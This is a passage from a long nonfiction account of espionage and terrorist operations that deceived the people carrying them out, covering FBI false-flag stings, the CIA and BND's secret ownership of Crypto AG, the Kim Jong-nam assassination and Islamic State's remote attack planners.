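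Pitts knew the man at his door, who had led him to the real KGB before. He could reasonably rely on that history, but it didn't show whom the man was working for now. Pitts's wife was more suspicious and reported her husband to the FBI soon after the visit, without knowing that the FBI had arranged it. Pitts pleaded guilty, and in 1997 a judge sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

In September 2009, an undercover FBI employee telephoned Stewart Nozette, an American space scientist the bureau was already investigating, and claimed to be from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. They met the same day at a Washington hotel. Nozette was easy to deceive because he had spent years as a paid consultant to an aerospace company owned by the Israeli government. According to the FBI's affidavit, he said, "I thought I was working for you already", and explained that he had always taken the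 company for a front.

Nozette seems to have checked very little. The approach confirmed something he already believed, and he was soon discussing payment and asking about an Israeli passport. He answered questions about secret satellite systems through a post office box and received $11,000 in cash. Prosecutors did not accuse Israel of wrongdoing. Nozette pleaded guilty to attempted espionage and received a 13-year sentence in 2012.

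Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy nuclear engineer, was far more careful. In April 2020 he mailed a sample of secret documents about submarine reactors to a foreign government and offered to sell more. That government gave the package to the FBI, which wrote to him in December, posing as the buyer. The court papers do not name the country, but The New York Times later identified it as Brazil.

Toebbe refused to meet anyone and worried that a hiding place chosen by the buyers would leave him exposed. He then told them he would be in Washington over Memorial Day weekend in May 2021 and suggested they prove who they were by displaying a signal, perhaps a flag on their roof, that he could see from the street. The FBI placed a signal at a location associated with the country, presumably with its government's help, and Toebbe reported that he had seen it. The FBI also sent him $10,000 in cryptocurrency.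 In June he left a memory card, hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich, at a spot the FBI had chosen in West Virginia, while his wife, Diana, kept watch. The FBI arrested them in October, and both later pleaded guilty and went to prison.

His test was good because an impostor acting alone would have struggled to pass it. But it could only show that the person writing to him had access to the building, and the impostor had that access because the real government was helping. Koos Vorrink's circle in the Netherlands had made a similar mistake when it trusted the announcement on Radio Oranje.

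Pitts and Toebbe had both offered secrets to a foreign government before the FBI approached them, and Nozette thought he was already supplying one. All three wanted the offer to be real, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how an ordinary person would respond to a stranger's request. But Toebbe's case shows that even a careful person may choose a test that an impostor can arrange to pass.

### The Jundallah claim

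A recruiter can also use a false flag to shift blame for an operation onto someone else. In January 2012 the journalist Mark Perry reported in *Foreign Policy* that Israeli intelligence officers had posed as CIA officers to recruit members of Jundallah, a Sunni militant group that carried out bombings and killings in Iran. He wrote that the officers carried American passports and money and did much of the recruiting in London. According to Perry, CIA memos from the last years of George W. Bush's presidency described the operation. If this was true, both Iran and the recruits would have had reason to blame the United States for Jundallah's attacks.

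Perry relied on unnamed current and former American officials, and the memos have not become public. An Israeli official called the story "absolute nonsense". Perry's sources also had a reason to tell it, since it cleared the CIA of supporting a group that the United States had by then listed as a terrorist organization.

Jundallah's leader, Abdolmalek Rigi, said on Iranian television after his capture in 2010 that Americans had offered him help. He may have been deceived by this false flag, but he was a prisoner whom Iran was about to execute, and he may have said what his captors wanted to hear. In 2014 The New York Times reported that American officials had informants inside Jundallah, so some members who thought they were talking to Americans may have been right.

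## Crypto AG, a company whose staff did not know its owners

Most employees of Crypto AG, a maker of cipher machines in the Swiss canton of Zug, thought they had ordinary jobs, whereas people recruited under a false flag knew they were keeping a secret. The employees designed, built and sold equipment that foreign ministries and armies used to protect their messages. From 1970 the company belonged to the CIA and the BND, which used it to sell machines whose messages they could read. The CIA continued alone after 1994, and the company sold its business in 2018.

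Most of the inside story comes from a 2004 CIA history and from BND papers, which journalists obtained but did not publish in full. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two Dutch specialists who advised the journalists, draws on both. The Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services (GPDel) also studied the CIA history. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), accepts the history as authentic but notes that the Americans who wrote it knew little about Switzerland and got some details about the country wrong.

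### From a private understanding to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG in 1952, had made his fortune from a cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. He was a friend of William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, and after the war he kept Friedman informed of improvements to his machines. By the early 1950s he was also giving the Americans information about his customers. In 1960 he signed an agreement with the CIA not to sell secure machines to certain countries. The CIA paid him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant.

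At first the Americans mainly kept good machines away from those countries, but in the mid-1960s they began supplying weak ones. Hagelin's CX-52 could repeat its pattern after a short time if the user set it up badly, which made the messages easy to break. Peter Jenks of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, removed these short cycles but gave the machine a movement he could predict. Crypto AG advertised the new version as more secure, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

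Electronic machines gave the NSA more ways to do this. They typically combined the message with a long stream of random-looking ones and zeros, which a receiving machine with the same key could reproduce and remove. The stream came from shift registers, rows of bits that move along one place at each step, while the machine fills the empty place by adding together bits from chosen positions. A single register with 16 places gives no real secrecy, because anyone who has 32 consecutive bits of its output can work out the rule and predict the rest. Designers therefore combine registers in more complicated ways. Customers chose their own key, but the manufacturer decided how the registers were combined, and the NSA could design a combination that looked random but left a shortcut for breaking the cipher.

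Customers had trouble noticing this because the machines worked and kept out most eavesdroppers. According to Crypto Museum, only one model, a voice encryptor called the CSE-280, hid the key in its transmissions. The codebreakers still needed computers and skill to read messages from the other models, but they could now do it.

In 1967 French and German intelligence offered to buy the company, and Hagelin told the CIA. After two years of hesitation, the Americans joined the Germans and excluded the French. Hagelin sold the company on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million by Crypto Museum's estimate. Eight days later the BND transferred half the shares to the CIA.

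The buyers hid behind several layers of ownership. A holding company in Liechtenstein owned Crypto AG, and the holding company belonged to whoever held its unregistered shares. The law firm that administered the holding company thought the buyer was a German trust company. The trust company thought it was acting for the West German government's property administration, which was passing the shares to the BND. The trust company did not know that the BND had given half the shares to the CIA.

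The owners also prepared a false answer for anyone who asked who was behind the Liechtenstein company. Siemens, the German electronics firm, had considered buying half of Crypto AG but withdrew in December 1969. It agreed instead to provide an advisory board and, if necessary, to pretend to be the owner. Even some people who knew part of the secret believed Siemens was the owner. When the services needed Motorola's help with a new machine, they told its chief executive, Bob Galvin, that the CIA and NSA were supplying the designs, but let him think that Siemens owned Crypto AG.

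### Who knew inside the company

The chief executives knew who the new owners were. Sture Nyberg had worked for Hagelin for years. His successor, Heinz Wagner, came from Siemens with no experience of ciphers, and the NSA trained him before he took over in 1976. Hagelin kept the sale from his own son, Bo, who had once expected to inherit the company. The CIA feared that Bo might expose the deal, but he died in a car crash five months after the sale.

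Other employees saw outside experts giving technical advice. The BND's cipher office passed its wishes to the advisory board from Siemens. The NSA worked through Intercom Associates, a consultancy that the CIA had set up as cover. Nora Mackebee, an NSA cryptographer, visited the factory as an Intercom consultant. Managers told the staff that their equipment was the best and that nobody could break it. Ruedi Hug, a former engineer, later said he felt betrayed.

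When NSA representatives visited the factory in August 1970, they saw that the engineers improved the machines for almost any customer who asked, and so would be hard to control. An engineer who did not know that a machine was meant to be weak would naturally fix the weakness.

### The engineers who improved the machines

Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, fixed weaknesses in several customers' machines. In 1974 he repaired a device for encrypting large volumes of traffic after the Austrians and Yugoslavs found a weakness that the BND's cipher office had put in it. He then fixed the CSE-280 for the Syrian army, which had noticed that it was weak. In late 1976 the NSA found out that this fix was why it could no longer read the Syrian traffic.

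Wagner dismissed Frutiger in March 1977. The NSA had opposed this because it thought he would be more dangerous as a resentful former employee, and it secretly tried to find him another job. Frutiger went to the Swiss federal police that year and told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export.

So he knew the secret by then, but it is unclear how long he had known. In 2020 he told the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag* that he had knowingly cooperated with the CIA and NSA and had left because of his conscience. According to the CIA history, he was fired for disloyalty. The minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola list him alongside Nyberg and representatives of Intercom Associates, which supports his claim that he knew about the American role. He may have cooperated for a time and then begun to help customers, but he was probably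 not an innocent engineer who discovered the truth by accident.

Jürg Spörndli is a better example of an unwitting expert. In 1978 the Egyptians complained about a teleprinter encryption device. The NSA designed a fix that it could still break with more computing power, but Spörndli had already designed one that the NSA could not break. After a dispute inside the company, the Egyptians got the NSA's version. The following February, Spörndli found that an attacker who knew 100 characters of an original message could break the HC-500 series, Crypto AG's main product line. The company had already sold more than 1,700 of the machines, and Jenks had expected his design to last at least 20 years. The NSA had to produce a stronger version whose messages it could still read.

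Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an engineer with a doctorate, in early 1978. She soon broke the HC-500 cipher and found faults in other products. She then began designing her own ciphers, including one the NSA could not break, for the HC-740 data encryptor. By the time the NSA found out, it was too late to stop production, and the company made 50 secure units. The owners accepted this because the buyers were banks. The NSA had meanwhile prepared a replacement chip that would have let it read messages encrypted by the machine.

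Later in 1978 two NSA employees flew to Frankfurt with a correction for the Yugoslavs, but Crypto AG's engineers had already given them another. In these cases the engineers caused trouble without leaking anything, because they wanted to do good work and each improvement could deprive the owners of a source. But the company needed capable engineers, because some customers employed mathematicians and would not have kept buying machines they could break themselves.

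Managers usually dealt with the problem by telling engineers to replace their own cipher with one from outside. The engineers could often see that the new cipher was weaker. Der Spiegel (1996) quoted a former employee, under the pseudonym Ernst Polzer, who had to clear his work with "people from Bad Godesberg", where the BND's cipher office was. Crypto Museum believes he was Frutiger. The instructions made many of the technical staff suspicious, but a company can have commercial or legal reasons for choosing a weaker design, such as export controls.

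### A scientist everyone could trust

After Frutiger left, the CIA and BND wanted a head of research who knew the secret. They eventually chose a man from Siemens, but he could not cope with having to satisfy angry customers and suspicious colleagues while hiding the reason for their complaints. He began to drink heavily, the company dismissed him after a road accident, and his replacement did little better.

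With help from Swedish intelligence, they then found Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor from Linköping whom the CIA code-named ATHENA. He joined around 1980 as a scientific adviser who reported directly to the chief executive, so he could intervene in designs without running the department. His colleagues, who called him Henry, respected his academic reputation. Like the witting officers of the National Student Association, he worked every day among people who did not know the secret, but he also had to persuade experts that his changes made technical sense. According to Crypto Museum, the hardest part of his job was explaining to his colleagues why he had to redo their ciphers.

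Widman was most convincing when he admitted a fault. He told customers that the HC-500 cipher was weak, that it predated him, and that he would fix it. His 1981 replacement resisted the kind of attack Spörndli had discovered, but the NSA could read it just as easily as before.

After fighting Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982, Argentina learned that the British and Americans had been reading its messages. Widman went to Buenos Aires and blamed the old analogue voice scramblers, which were in fact insecure. He falsely assured the Argentines that nobody had broken their HC-500 machines, and they kept buying from Crypto AG.

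Widman also insisted on sharing the company's technical secrets with Swedish intelligence and refused to weaken machines for certain customers. The owners could not easily have overruled or replaced him. He retired in 1995 with doubts about what the CIA would do as sole owner, since he thought the two services had restrained each other.

### What the codebreakers could read

The CIA history, as Crypto Museum reports it, claims that by 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 per cent of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and would have read 29 per cent or less without Crypto AG. By the end of the decade it was reading 96 per cent of the traffic from the electronic machines that the two services had influenced, compared with 7 per cent from new machines made by Gretag, an independent Swiss competitor. In 1988 the NSA deciphered 19,000 Iranian messages, or 80 to 90 per cent of the country's traffic.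 The history also says the machines revealed in 1989 that Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, was hiding in the Vatican embassy.

An intelligence service made these claims about its own success, and outsiders cannot check them. They measure how many messages the NSA could read, which is little evidence of how much difference reading them made. The coverage also had large gaps because the Soviet Union and China relied on their own cipher technology, as The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals About the Nature of US* (2020) points out. Still, Crypto AG had more than 100 countries as customers, according to Swissinfo.

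### Hans Bühler in Tehran

Hans Bühler was one of Crypto AG's best salesmen and often visited Iran. He flew there for six days in March 1992, and the Iranians arrested him on charges that included spying and bribery. Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* notes that the charges did not mention manipulated machines. The CIA later thought Iran had wanted someone to exchange for an Iranian under arrest in Switzerland.

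His interrogators questioned him three times a day for nine months. He told them everything about his Iranian contacts, which led to another 15 arrests, but he could not tell them who owned the company because he did not know. The CIA could not be sure of this at the time and feared what he might say. His ignorance protected the CIA's secret, but it also left him with nothing to confess that might have ended the questioning. University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* makes the broader criticism that employees travelled to customer countries to service machines without knowing how much danger they would face if those countries discovered the deception.

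Iran set bail at $1 million, more than the company could raise. The CIA agreed to pay half, but the White House refused the next day, so the BND paid it all and sent the money through the West German property administration that had helped to hide the purchase. Bühler came home in January 1993, severely traumatized and convinced that his employer had done too little for him. He began telling reporters that the machines contained weaknesses for the benefit of German and American intelligence. The chief executive, Michael Grupe, dismissed him in March, although the owners had again wanted to keep a difficult employee.

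At Zurich airport, a journalist had slipped a telephone number into Bühler's pocket. Bühler found it a week after his dismissal, called it, and reached Frutiger, who knew about the rigged designs. Journalists wanted to print Bühler's story. By early 1994 he was saying, correctly, that the BND owned the company through the property administration.

### Exposure without proof

Bühler appeared on Swiss and Austrian television on 23 March 1994, and the journalist Res Strehle published a book about him at the same time. Frutiger spoke on the programme in silhouette with his voice distorted. Grupe replied that the allegations came from disgruntled employees, and that the German and Swiss governments would never have bought the company's equipment if the Germans had been rigging it. The company could sell secure machines to some governments and weak ones to others, so these purchases did not disprove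 the allegations, though Grupe's argument sounded reasonable. Strehle's book also suggested, without good evidence, that Bo Hagelin's death was suspicious, which made the book easier to dismiss.

The Swiss federal police had already investigated Frutiger's first complaint without a clear result. Army specialists waited until 1982 to examine a suitable machine from a neighbouring country, and in 1983 they reported that they could neither prove nor disprove manipulation. The circuits did not match the user manual, but that alone did not show that anyone had weakened them on purpose.

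In 1994 the police questioned Bühler and 20 other people, including current and former employees, directors and members of the advisory board. According to GPDel, only two could describe alleged manipulation, and the rest had just heard rumours. Frutiger began to change his statements and claimed that the silhouette on television was not his. One former engineer told the police that he had proof but that a confidentiality agreement prevented him from producing it. The police did not find enough to open criminal proceedings.

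Swiss military intelligence could have told them the answer, because it had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. It did not tell the political leadership. The CIA history also claims that a Swiss intelligence official offered to ensure that any investigation would find no manipulation. The parliamentary delegation found no evidence that politicians had improperly influenced the police, but that does not rule out interference by intelligence officials. The history's mistakes about Switzerland are a reason for caution about its claim.

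The company sued Bühler, and the CIA hoped to drag out the case until he ran out of money or patience. In September 1995 he broke a court order by speaking to Scott Shane of The Baltimore Sun. He then settled, agreeing to declare his accusations groundless and to pay 100,000 francs each time he spoke to the press. He died in July 2018 without learning the whole story.

Shane and his colleague Tom Bowman published their article on 10 December 1995. They had obtained the minutes of the 1975 Motorola meeting, which named Mackebee among the consultants, and they identified her as an NSA employee. This was much better evidence than former staff's recollections. Crypto AG, which the CIA and BND had bought 25 years earlier, called the report "pure invention" and "old hearsay". According to *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), a posting to an internet mailing list, the company also complained that such tales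 went back 25 years or more.

The ownership remained secret until February 2020, when ZDF in Germany, The Washington Post and the Swiss broadcaster SRF published findings from the CIA and BND documents. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) describes their joint work. In November the Swiss delegation reported that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation and used its results, later with American consent. Because of this cooperation, the delegation held the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto AG had done.

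A new company, Crypto International, had bought much of the old one's business in 2018. Its Swedish owner may not have known about the CIA's involvement. The government suspended the new company's general export licence, a decision the delegation considered unjustified. In July 2020 the company was preparing to lay off 83 of its 85 employees.

### Why customers kept buying

The early reports did some damage. The Bühler affair helped persuade the BND to leave, as did a shortage of money and unease about spying on Germany's European partners. The CIA agreed to buy the BND's share in December 1993 and completed the purchase the following June. But most customers had only rumours and a Swiss company's denials to go on, and they had already spent a great deal on its machines.

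Customers who suspected Crypto AG also had few safe alternatives. According to BND sources, Western services owned or influenced most of the companies that sold cipher machines. The Egyptians left Crypto AG for an Austrian supplier that the BND controlled. When Chile threatened to buy from the American firm Datotek, Widman told the Chileans that Datotek would not get an export licence, knowing that the NSA could block it. Gretag was independent, so the services spread damaging stories about its equipment. Iraq did better by making its own machines.

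Some customers found a weakness and kept quiet about it. When the Argentine navy discovered the fault in the HC-500 in 1979, it summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires and accepted the NSA's correction. The navy also wanted help reading its neighbours' messages and a promise that Crypto AG would not warn the neighbours.

Changes in technology eventually harmed Crypto AG more than the newspaper reports did. Academic researchers were learning to detect weak ciphers, and governments could use good published ones in ordinary software. The company had stopped making reliable profits by the late 1980s. A commercial owner might have closed it, but the CIA kept it running for as long as the intelligence was worth the expense.

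### ANOM and the Lebanese pagers

The FBI used a similar method against criminals between 2018 and 2021. After it shut down a company that sold them encrypted phones, an informant offered the bureau ANOM, a replacement he was developing. He supplied distributors who already knew him, and they sold the phones to people who trusted them. Neither the distributors nor the users knew that the phones sent a copy of every message to the police. The US Justice Department counted about 12,000 devices, 27 million messages and more than 800 arrests. In March 2021 an anonymous blogger reported that an ANOM phone was exchanging data with suspicious servers, but the operation continued until June. Like Bühler, the distributors did not know who was behind their product, but they did know they were in a secretive business. American prosecutors charged 17 people with running or distributing the service.

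In September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded in an attack that Crypto Museum attributes to Israeli intelligence. Two months later, Israel's prime minister acknowledged approving it. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company that said it had licensed its name to BAC Consulting, a small firm in Budapest. BAC's director said she was only an intermediary. Two former Israeli intelligence officers later told American television that neither Gold Apollo nor a saleswoman whom Hezbollah already trusted had known whom they were dealing with. Nobody has independently confirmed how much each of them knew. The people who sold the pagers had to remain ignorant only until the explosions, whereas Crypto AG's staff had to remain so for decades while they opened up the machines and talked to customers.

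## The killing of Kim Jong-nam and the two women who said they were filming a prank

On the morning of 13 February 2017, someone wiped a banned nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the exiled half-brother of North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, in a departure hall at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died within two hours. Malaysia charged two women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, with his murder. Both said they thought they were acting in a prank video.

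If the two women were telling the truth, they did not know who employed them, what the job was for, what they were doing to Kim, or that there was any secret. Like the people who sold the pagers to Hezbollah, they had to stay ignorant only until the attack was over.

Neither woman testified. Most of the evidence about their recruitment comes from their lawyers, who put the women's police statements, messages and videos to the chief investigator, Wan Azirul Nizam Che Wan Aziz, in cross-examination. He confirmed some of it, and witnesses in Vietnam supported other parts.

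### Recruitment and rehearsal

Huong had appeared in prank videos before she met any North Koreans. In 2016 a Vietnamese man with a YouTube channel paid her about $13 for each of two videos, according to BenarNews' *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says*. One involved a puzzle on a tablet and the other a toy crocodile.

In December 2016 she met a man she knew as Mr Y in a Hanoi bar. The bar's owner, a friend of hers, later told Vietnamese police about the recruitment. The friend had introduced her to a "Korean man" who wanted to make a funny video, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kim Jong-nam murder suspect explains how North Koreans recruited her*. Malaysian police identified him as Ri Ji Hyon, a 33-year-old North Korean.

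On 2 February 2017 a security camera at Hanoi airport filmed Huong waiting in the arrivals hall. She ran up to a Vietnamese civil servant, apparently touched his face from behind, and walked away. She received $100. Two days later she flew to Malaysia. *Kim murder suspect thought face-smearing was prank* (Ng, 2018), an Associated Press report on her police statement, adds that she played a similar prank, using baby cream Mr Y gave her, at Kuala Lumpur airport two days before the killing.

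Aisyah's recruitment began on 5 January 2017, when a taxi driver introduced her to a man called James at a Kuala Lumpur shopping mall. James said he was Japanese, but he was a North Korean named Ri Ji U. Her lawyer said, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Jong Nam murder* (2018), that she first watched another woman play pranks, then played three of her own near a fountain and received 400 ringgit, about $100. Malay Mail (2018) reported that Wan Azirul agreed James had paid her for a prank but said he did not know where or when it had taken place.

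She worked on at least five more days that month, at two hotels, two malls and the airport where Kim would die. KSL's *Court told woman in Kim Jong Nam killing was paid for pranks* gives her pay as 650 ringgit a day, including taxi fares. On 16 January James gave her another 1,500 ringgit for a flight to Cambodia, where she was to play more pranks.

### The morning of 13 February

Shortly before nine, two of the men met the women at the airport. Mr Y put a liquid on Huong's hands, and a man called Mr Chang put a liquid on Aisyah's. Free Malaysia Today's *Jong Nam murder* (2017) reports police testimony that Mr Y took instructions from an older man, known as Hanamori, "grandpa" or "uncle". Huong said Mr Y told her to rub her hands together and smear the liquid on the target's face, and that this video mattered because it would go on YouTube.

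Security video shows Huong coming up behind Kim near the check-in machines, clasping both hands over his face and running off. It does not show Aisyah touching him. According to Fulton Sun's *Video of fatal attack on Kim Jong Nam shown*, Wan Azirul identified a figure running away in another direction as Aisyah. The women then hurried to washrooms on different floors.

Hanamori, Mr Chang and Mr Y changed clothes and went to the airport's main terminal. A fourth man checked out of an airport hotel and joined them in the departure hall, according to Arab News' *Kim Jong-Nam trial sees airport video of male suspects*. All four left Malaysia within hours, and police believe they reached Pyongyang via Dubai and Vladivostok.

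Huong did not leave. She said she had arranged to film another prank, and on 15 February she went back to the airport for it. She could not reach Mr Y, and the police arrested her there. They arrested Aisyah the next day.

### How rehearsal hid the act

The men had to get each woman to do something to a stranger that she would presumably have refused to do if she had understood it. If they had made up a story that morning, either woman might have wondered why anyone wanted liquid rubbed on a man's face. Instead, they had each woman do nearly the same thing several times when it was harmless. Any doubts would have come up during those early pranks, and each time the stranger was at worst annoyed and James or Mr Y paid her. By 13 February she had good reason to expect the same result.

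MI5's double agents had also built trust by sending true reports before false ones. But the German officers who read those reports knew an enemy might be deceiving them. An actress in prank videos has no such reason to be suspicious. She expects to surprise strangers, work for an unseen camera and leave quickly, so the cover story explained most of what might otherwise have seemed odd.

The rehearsals also taught the women the movements, and presumably let the organizers see whether each woman would go through with the prank in a crowded place and how people nearby reacted.

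The final act differed slightly from the earlier ones. Huong noticed that the liquid was oily and smelly, unlike the baby cream, and Mr Y had told her to leave the scene immediately. Neither difference seems to have stopped her, perhaps because the attack took only a few seconds.

This method could work only once with the same women. When they learned the man was dead, they would understand what they had done and have every reason to tell the police about the men who hired them. The organizers dealt with this by leaving the country, and they made no known arrangements for the women to escape.

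### What the women knew

The Malaysian police rejected the women's story from the start. Khaosod English's *Duped Into Killing Kim* (2017) reports that when the women told their embassies they had believed it was a prank, the police replied that both knew what they were doing and had been trained to wash their hands straight afterwards. The prosecutors' case rested largely on airport video that showed both women holding their hands away from their bodies as they rushed to the washrooms, which suggested that they knew the liquid was dangerous. One prosecutor told the court that it was absurd to think they had not known.

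Huong had told the police that nobody instructed her to wash her hands or hold them away from her body, but that the liquid felt unpleasant. She said she had gone to another floor because Mr Y wanted her out of the area, and that she had not thought the liquid was poison because it did not burn her skin or make her ill.

She had not washed off the baby cream two days earlier, which helps the prosecution a little because it shows that she treated the second substance differently. But most people would wash off a smelly oil sooner than hand cream. It is also hard to believe that she would have let someone put a nerve agent on her bare palms if she had known what it was. The video cannot rule out that she suspected it was harmful without knowing that it could kill.

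The earlier pranks do not settle whether the two women knew the plan, because accomplices who knew it would also have needed to practise. The defence saw a series of paid jobs that had led the women to expect another harmless one, while the prosecution saw the same outings as training for a murder.

Huong's behaviour after the killing is more useful evidence. She had a ticket home for 23 February, ten days after the attack, and had kept the contaminated clothes. Wan Azirul did not accept that she had been tricked, but he agreed that she could have fled and got rid of the clothes if she had known. Above all, she went back to the airport two days after the attack. A murderer might stay in the city to avoid attention, but she would have little reason to return to the scene and look for her accomplice.

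*North Korea* (2017), a news article published four days after the killing, reports that, according to hotel staff, a suspect, apparently Huong, had changed her appearance and moved between hotels several times before her arrest. This makes her look less innocent. If the account is true, she may have been hiding, but she may also have been looking for cheap rooms and a new look for her videos. None of this explains why she went back to the airport.

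Aisyah had exchanged messages with James under the name Alice. She had also taken photos and videos of him on her phone, and some of them were on her Facebook page. Someone who knew she was helping to prepare a murder would probably have been more careful. Wan Azirul told the court that he had not investigated these pictures or the details of her flight to Cambodia.

The women were probably deceived about what they were doing. The Hanoi video and the bar owner's statement support Huong's account of her recruitment, and Wan Azirul confirmed that James had paid Aisyah. It is less certain that neither woman suspected anything on the day of the killing, since the evidence is mostly what they said after their arrest.

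### A trial without a verdict on the deception

On 16 August 2018, Judge Azmi Ariffin ruled that the women had a case to answer, which in Malaysia means that the prosecution's evidence would be enough to convict them if the defence did not rebut it. He found that he could infer a "well-planned conspiracy" between the women and the four men who had left. *Judge Finds Conspiracy to Kill Kim With VX, Women to Testify* (Ng, 2018) quotes him as not having the "slightest doubt" that the women had rushed to the washrooms only to remove the poison. *Kim Jong-nam murder* (Bernama, 2018) adds that he thought their faces looked tense on the video.

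The judge also rejected the prank defence, at least for now. "The sole purpose of a prank is fun," he said (Azmi and Mustafa, 2018, *Malaysia*). This was a poor answer to the women's argument that the men had lied to them about the purpose. His reading of their faces was not strong evidence either, since an actress about to play a trick on a stranger may also look tense. But he had not yet heard from the women, and he told them it was now up to them to explain their conduct.

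The two women never testified at their trial. Their lawyers first asked for the statements that witnesses had given to the police, and in January 2019 the Court of Appeal ordered the prosecution to hand them over. On 11 March, when Huong was due to testify, prosecutors withdrew the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason in court, and she flew home.

Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer* reports that Malaysia's attorney general wrote to the Indonesian government that he had considered the two countries' "good relations" in freeing Aisyah. DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* notes that the evidence against her was also weaker, because the clearest pictures showed Huong. But the judge had found a case against both women, and Huong's lawyer said it was discrimination to free only one.

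After the Vietnamese government appealed on her behalf, prosecutors offered Huong a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous weapons or means. She pleaded guilty on 1 April. The judge sentenced her to three years and four months from the date of her arrest, and with the usual reduction she was released on 3 May. Her plea is weak evidence of what she knew, because a murder conviction carried a mandatory death sentence and the offer let her go home within weeks.

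So no court decided whether the men had duped the two women. A completed trial might have ended with the women convicted, or acquitted for lack of proof of what they knew, as some later trials of people recruited for sabotage in the Russia–Ukraine war did. In September 2019 the Federal Court dismissed the prosecution's remaining appeal, which concerned the witness statements, because the issue was no longer live, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Jong Nam case legal precedent favours accused whose defence is called* (2019).

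### How the police reached the North Koreans

The women could give the police only nicknames, descriptions and what was on their phones. But on 19 February, six days after the killing, the police named the four men who had left, all North Koreans. NK News' *Seven more North Koreans linked to Kim Jong Nam's death* reports that they had entered Malaysia between 31 January and 7 February. Mr Y had arrived on 4 February, the same day as Huong.

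Airport cameras had filmed the men before and after the attack, and the police intelligence branch identified them. They had travelled on North Korean passports, and two North Korean officials had met them on their way out. Radio Free Asia's *Malaysian Police* identifies one as Hyon Kwang Song, a second secretary at the embassy, and the other as Kim Uk Il, the local manager of Air Koryo, the state airline. Footage described by NDTV shows the airline manager helping three of the suspects check in. The two officials told the police they were there to help any North Korean citizen leaving on a flight.

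Hong reports in *Police name 5th N. Korean suspect in Jong-nam's murder* that the police got the name of a fifth man, Ri Ji U, from Aisyah's phone, though they never found him on video. The court record is confusing because the police also gave the name James to O Jong Gil, one of the four who flew out. Some reports merge the two men and say that Ri Ji U fled within hours. He more likely stayed in Kuala Lumpur, took refuge in the embassy with the two officials, and left at the end of March.

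The victim's identity also suggested North Korean involvement, since few others had a reason to kill him. South Korean intelligence blamed the North almost at once. By 23 February, Pinkston (2017), in *Kim Jong-nam's Murder*, thought the North Korean government was almost certainly responsible. North Korea denied responsibility and attributed the death to a heart attack.

Malaysia never officially accused North Korea of the killing. The prosecutor said there was no evidence of a North Korean conspiracy. The judge could not rule out a political assassination but found no concrete proof of one. The government did expel the North Korean ambassador, and North Korea responded by barring nine Malaysians from leaving. Malaysia let the three men in the embassy go home when the two countries settled that dispute.

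The women's ignorance hardly slowed the investigation, because the organizers had met them in person and then walked through an airport full of cameras. But it helped keep the plot secret beforehand, and by the time the police had the four men's names, they were out of reach. Aisyah and Huong each spent more than two years in custody.

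## Islamic State planners who directed attacks by encrypted message

The North Koreans who hired Aisyah and Huong had to meet them in person, and airport cameras filmed the men leaving. Islamic State, the jihadist group that ruled parts of Syria and Iraq from 2014, used virtual planners to direct attackers it had never met. These planners were members who mostly stayed in its territory and guided people in other countries through online messages.

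Unlike Aisyah and Huong, who were probably unwitting, most of the attackers had sought out Islamic State and knew that they were going to kill for it. But they usually did not know who was writing to them, and some knew nothing about the people who supplied their weapons. Their ignorance protected the planner and the suppliers, but the planner did not need it to make them act. The exception was a man in Sydney who did not know that his brothers were trying to put a bomb in his luggage.

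### The planner's job

According to HSToday, Thomas Hegghammer and Petter Nesser seem to have been the first researchers to treat such plots as a separate type, in 2015. The site's definition requires sustained online contact with Islamic State operatives who gave encouragement, instructions or advice. It excludes attackers with a physical connection to the group, such as those who had trained or fought with it.

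*ISIL's Virtual Planners* (Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, 2017) describes planners who helped choose the target and timing and stayed in touch with the attacker until the attack. It argues that a planner could do for a lone attacker what a local cell used to do, including talking him out of his doubts.

One of the busiest planners called himself Abu Issa al-Amriki. In December 2015 Emanuel Lutchman, a 25-year-old from Rochester, New York, wrote to him hoping to join the group abroad. Al-Amriki told him that the Syrian border was closed and suggested an attack at home on New Year's Eve, less than a week away. When Lutchman wavered, al-Amriki reassured him. *Not 'lone wolves' after all* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the two were in contact for five days and that Lutchman apparently never heard al-Amriki's voice or saw a photograph of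 him.

Researchers disagree about how closely Islamic State's leaders supervised the planners. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman describe a hierarchy that assigned each planner a region based on his nationality and languages. Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens, who studied the American cases, says in Rappler's *Study* that planners seemed to be "left largely to their own devices". Both could be right, since the group may have assigned each planner a country and let him decide what to do there. In that case, even an attacker who knew he was serving Islamic State could not know whether its leaders had heard of his plan.

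### The Hyderabad cell

The New York Times obtained the interrogation records of three men arrested in Hyderabad, India, in 2016, which give one of the most detailed accounts of a remotely directed plot. Mohammed Ibrahim Yazdani, a 30-year-old engineer, had found al-Amriki on Twitter and asked him for help reaching Syria. After Yazdani's visa applications had failed for months, al-Amriki told him to work for Islamic State in India instead. Yazdani recruited relatives and friends into a cell of eight, and the planners vetted each new member.

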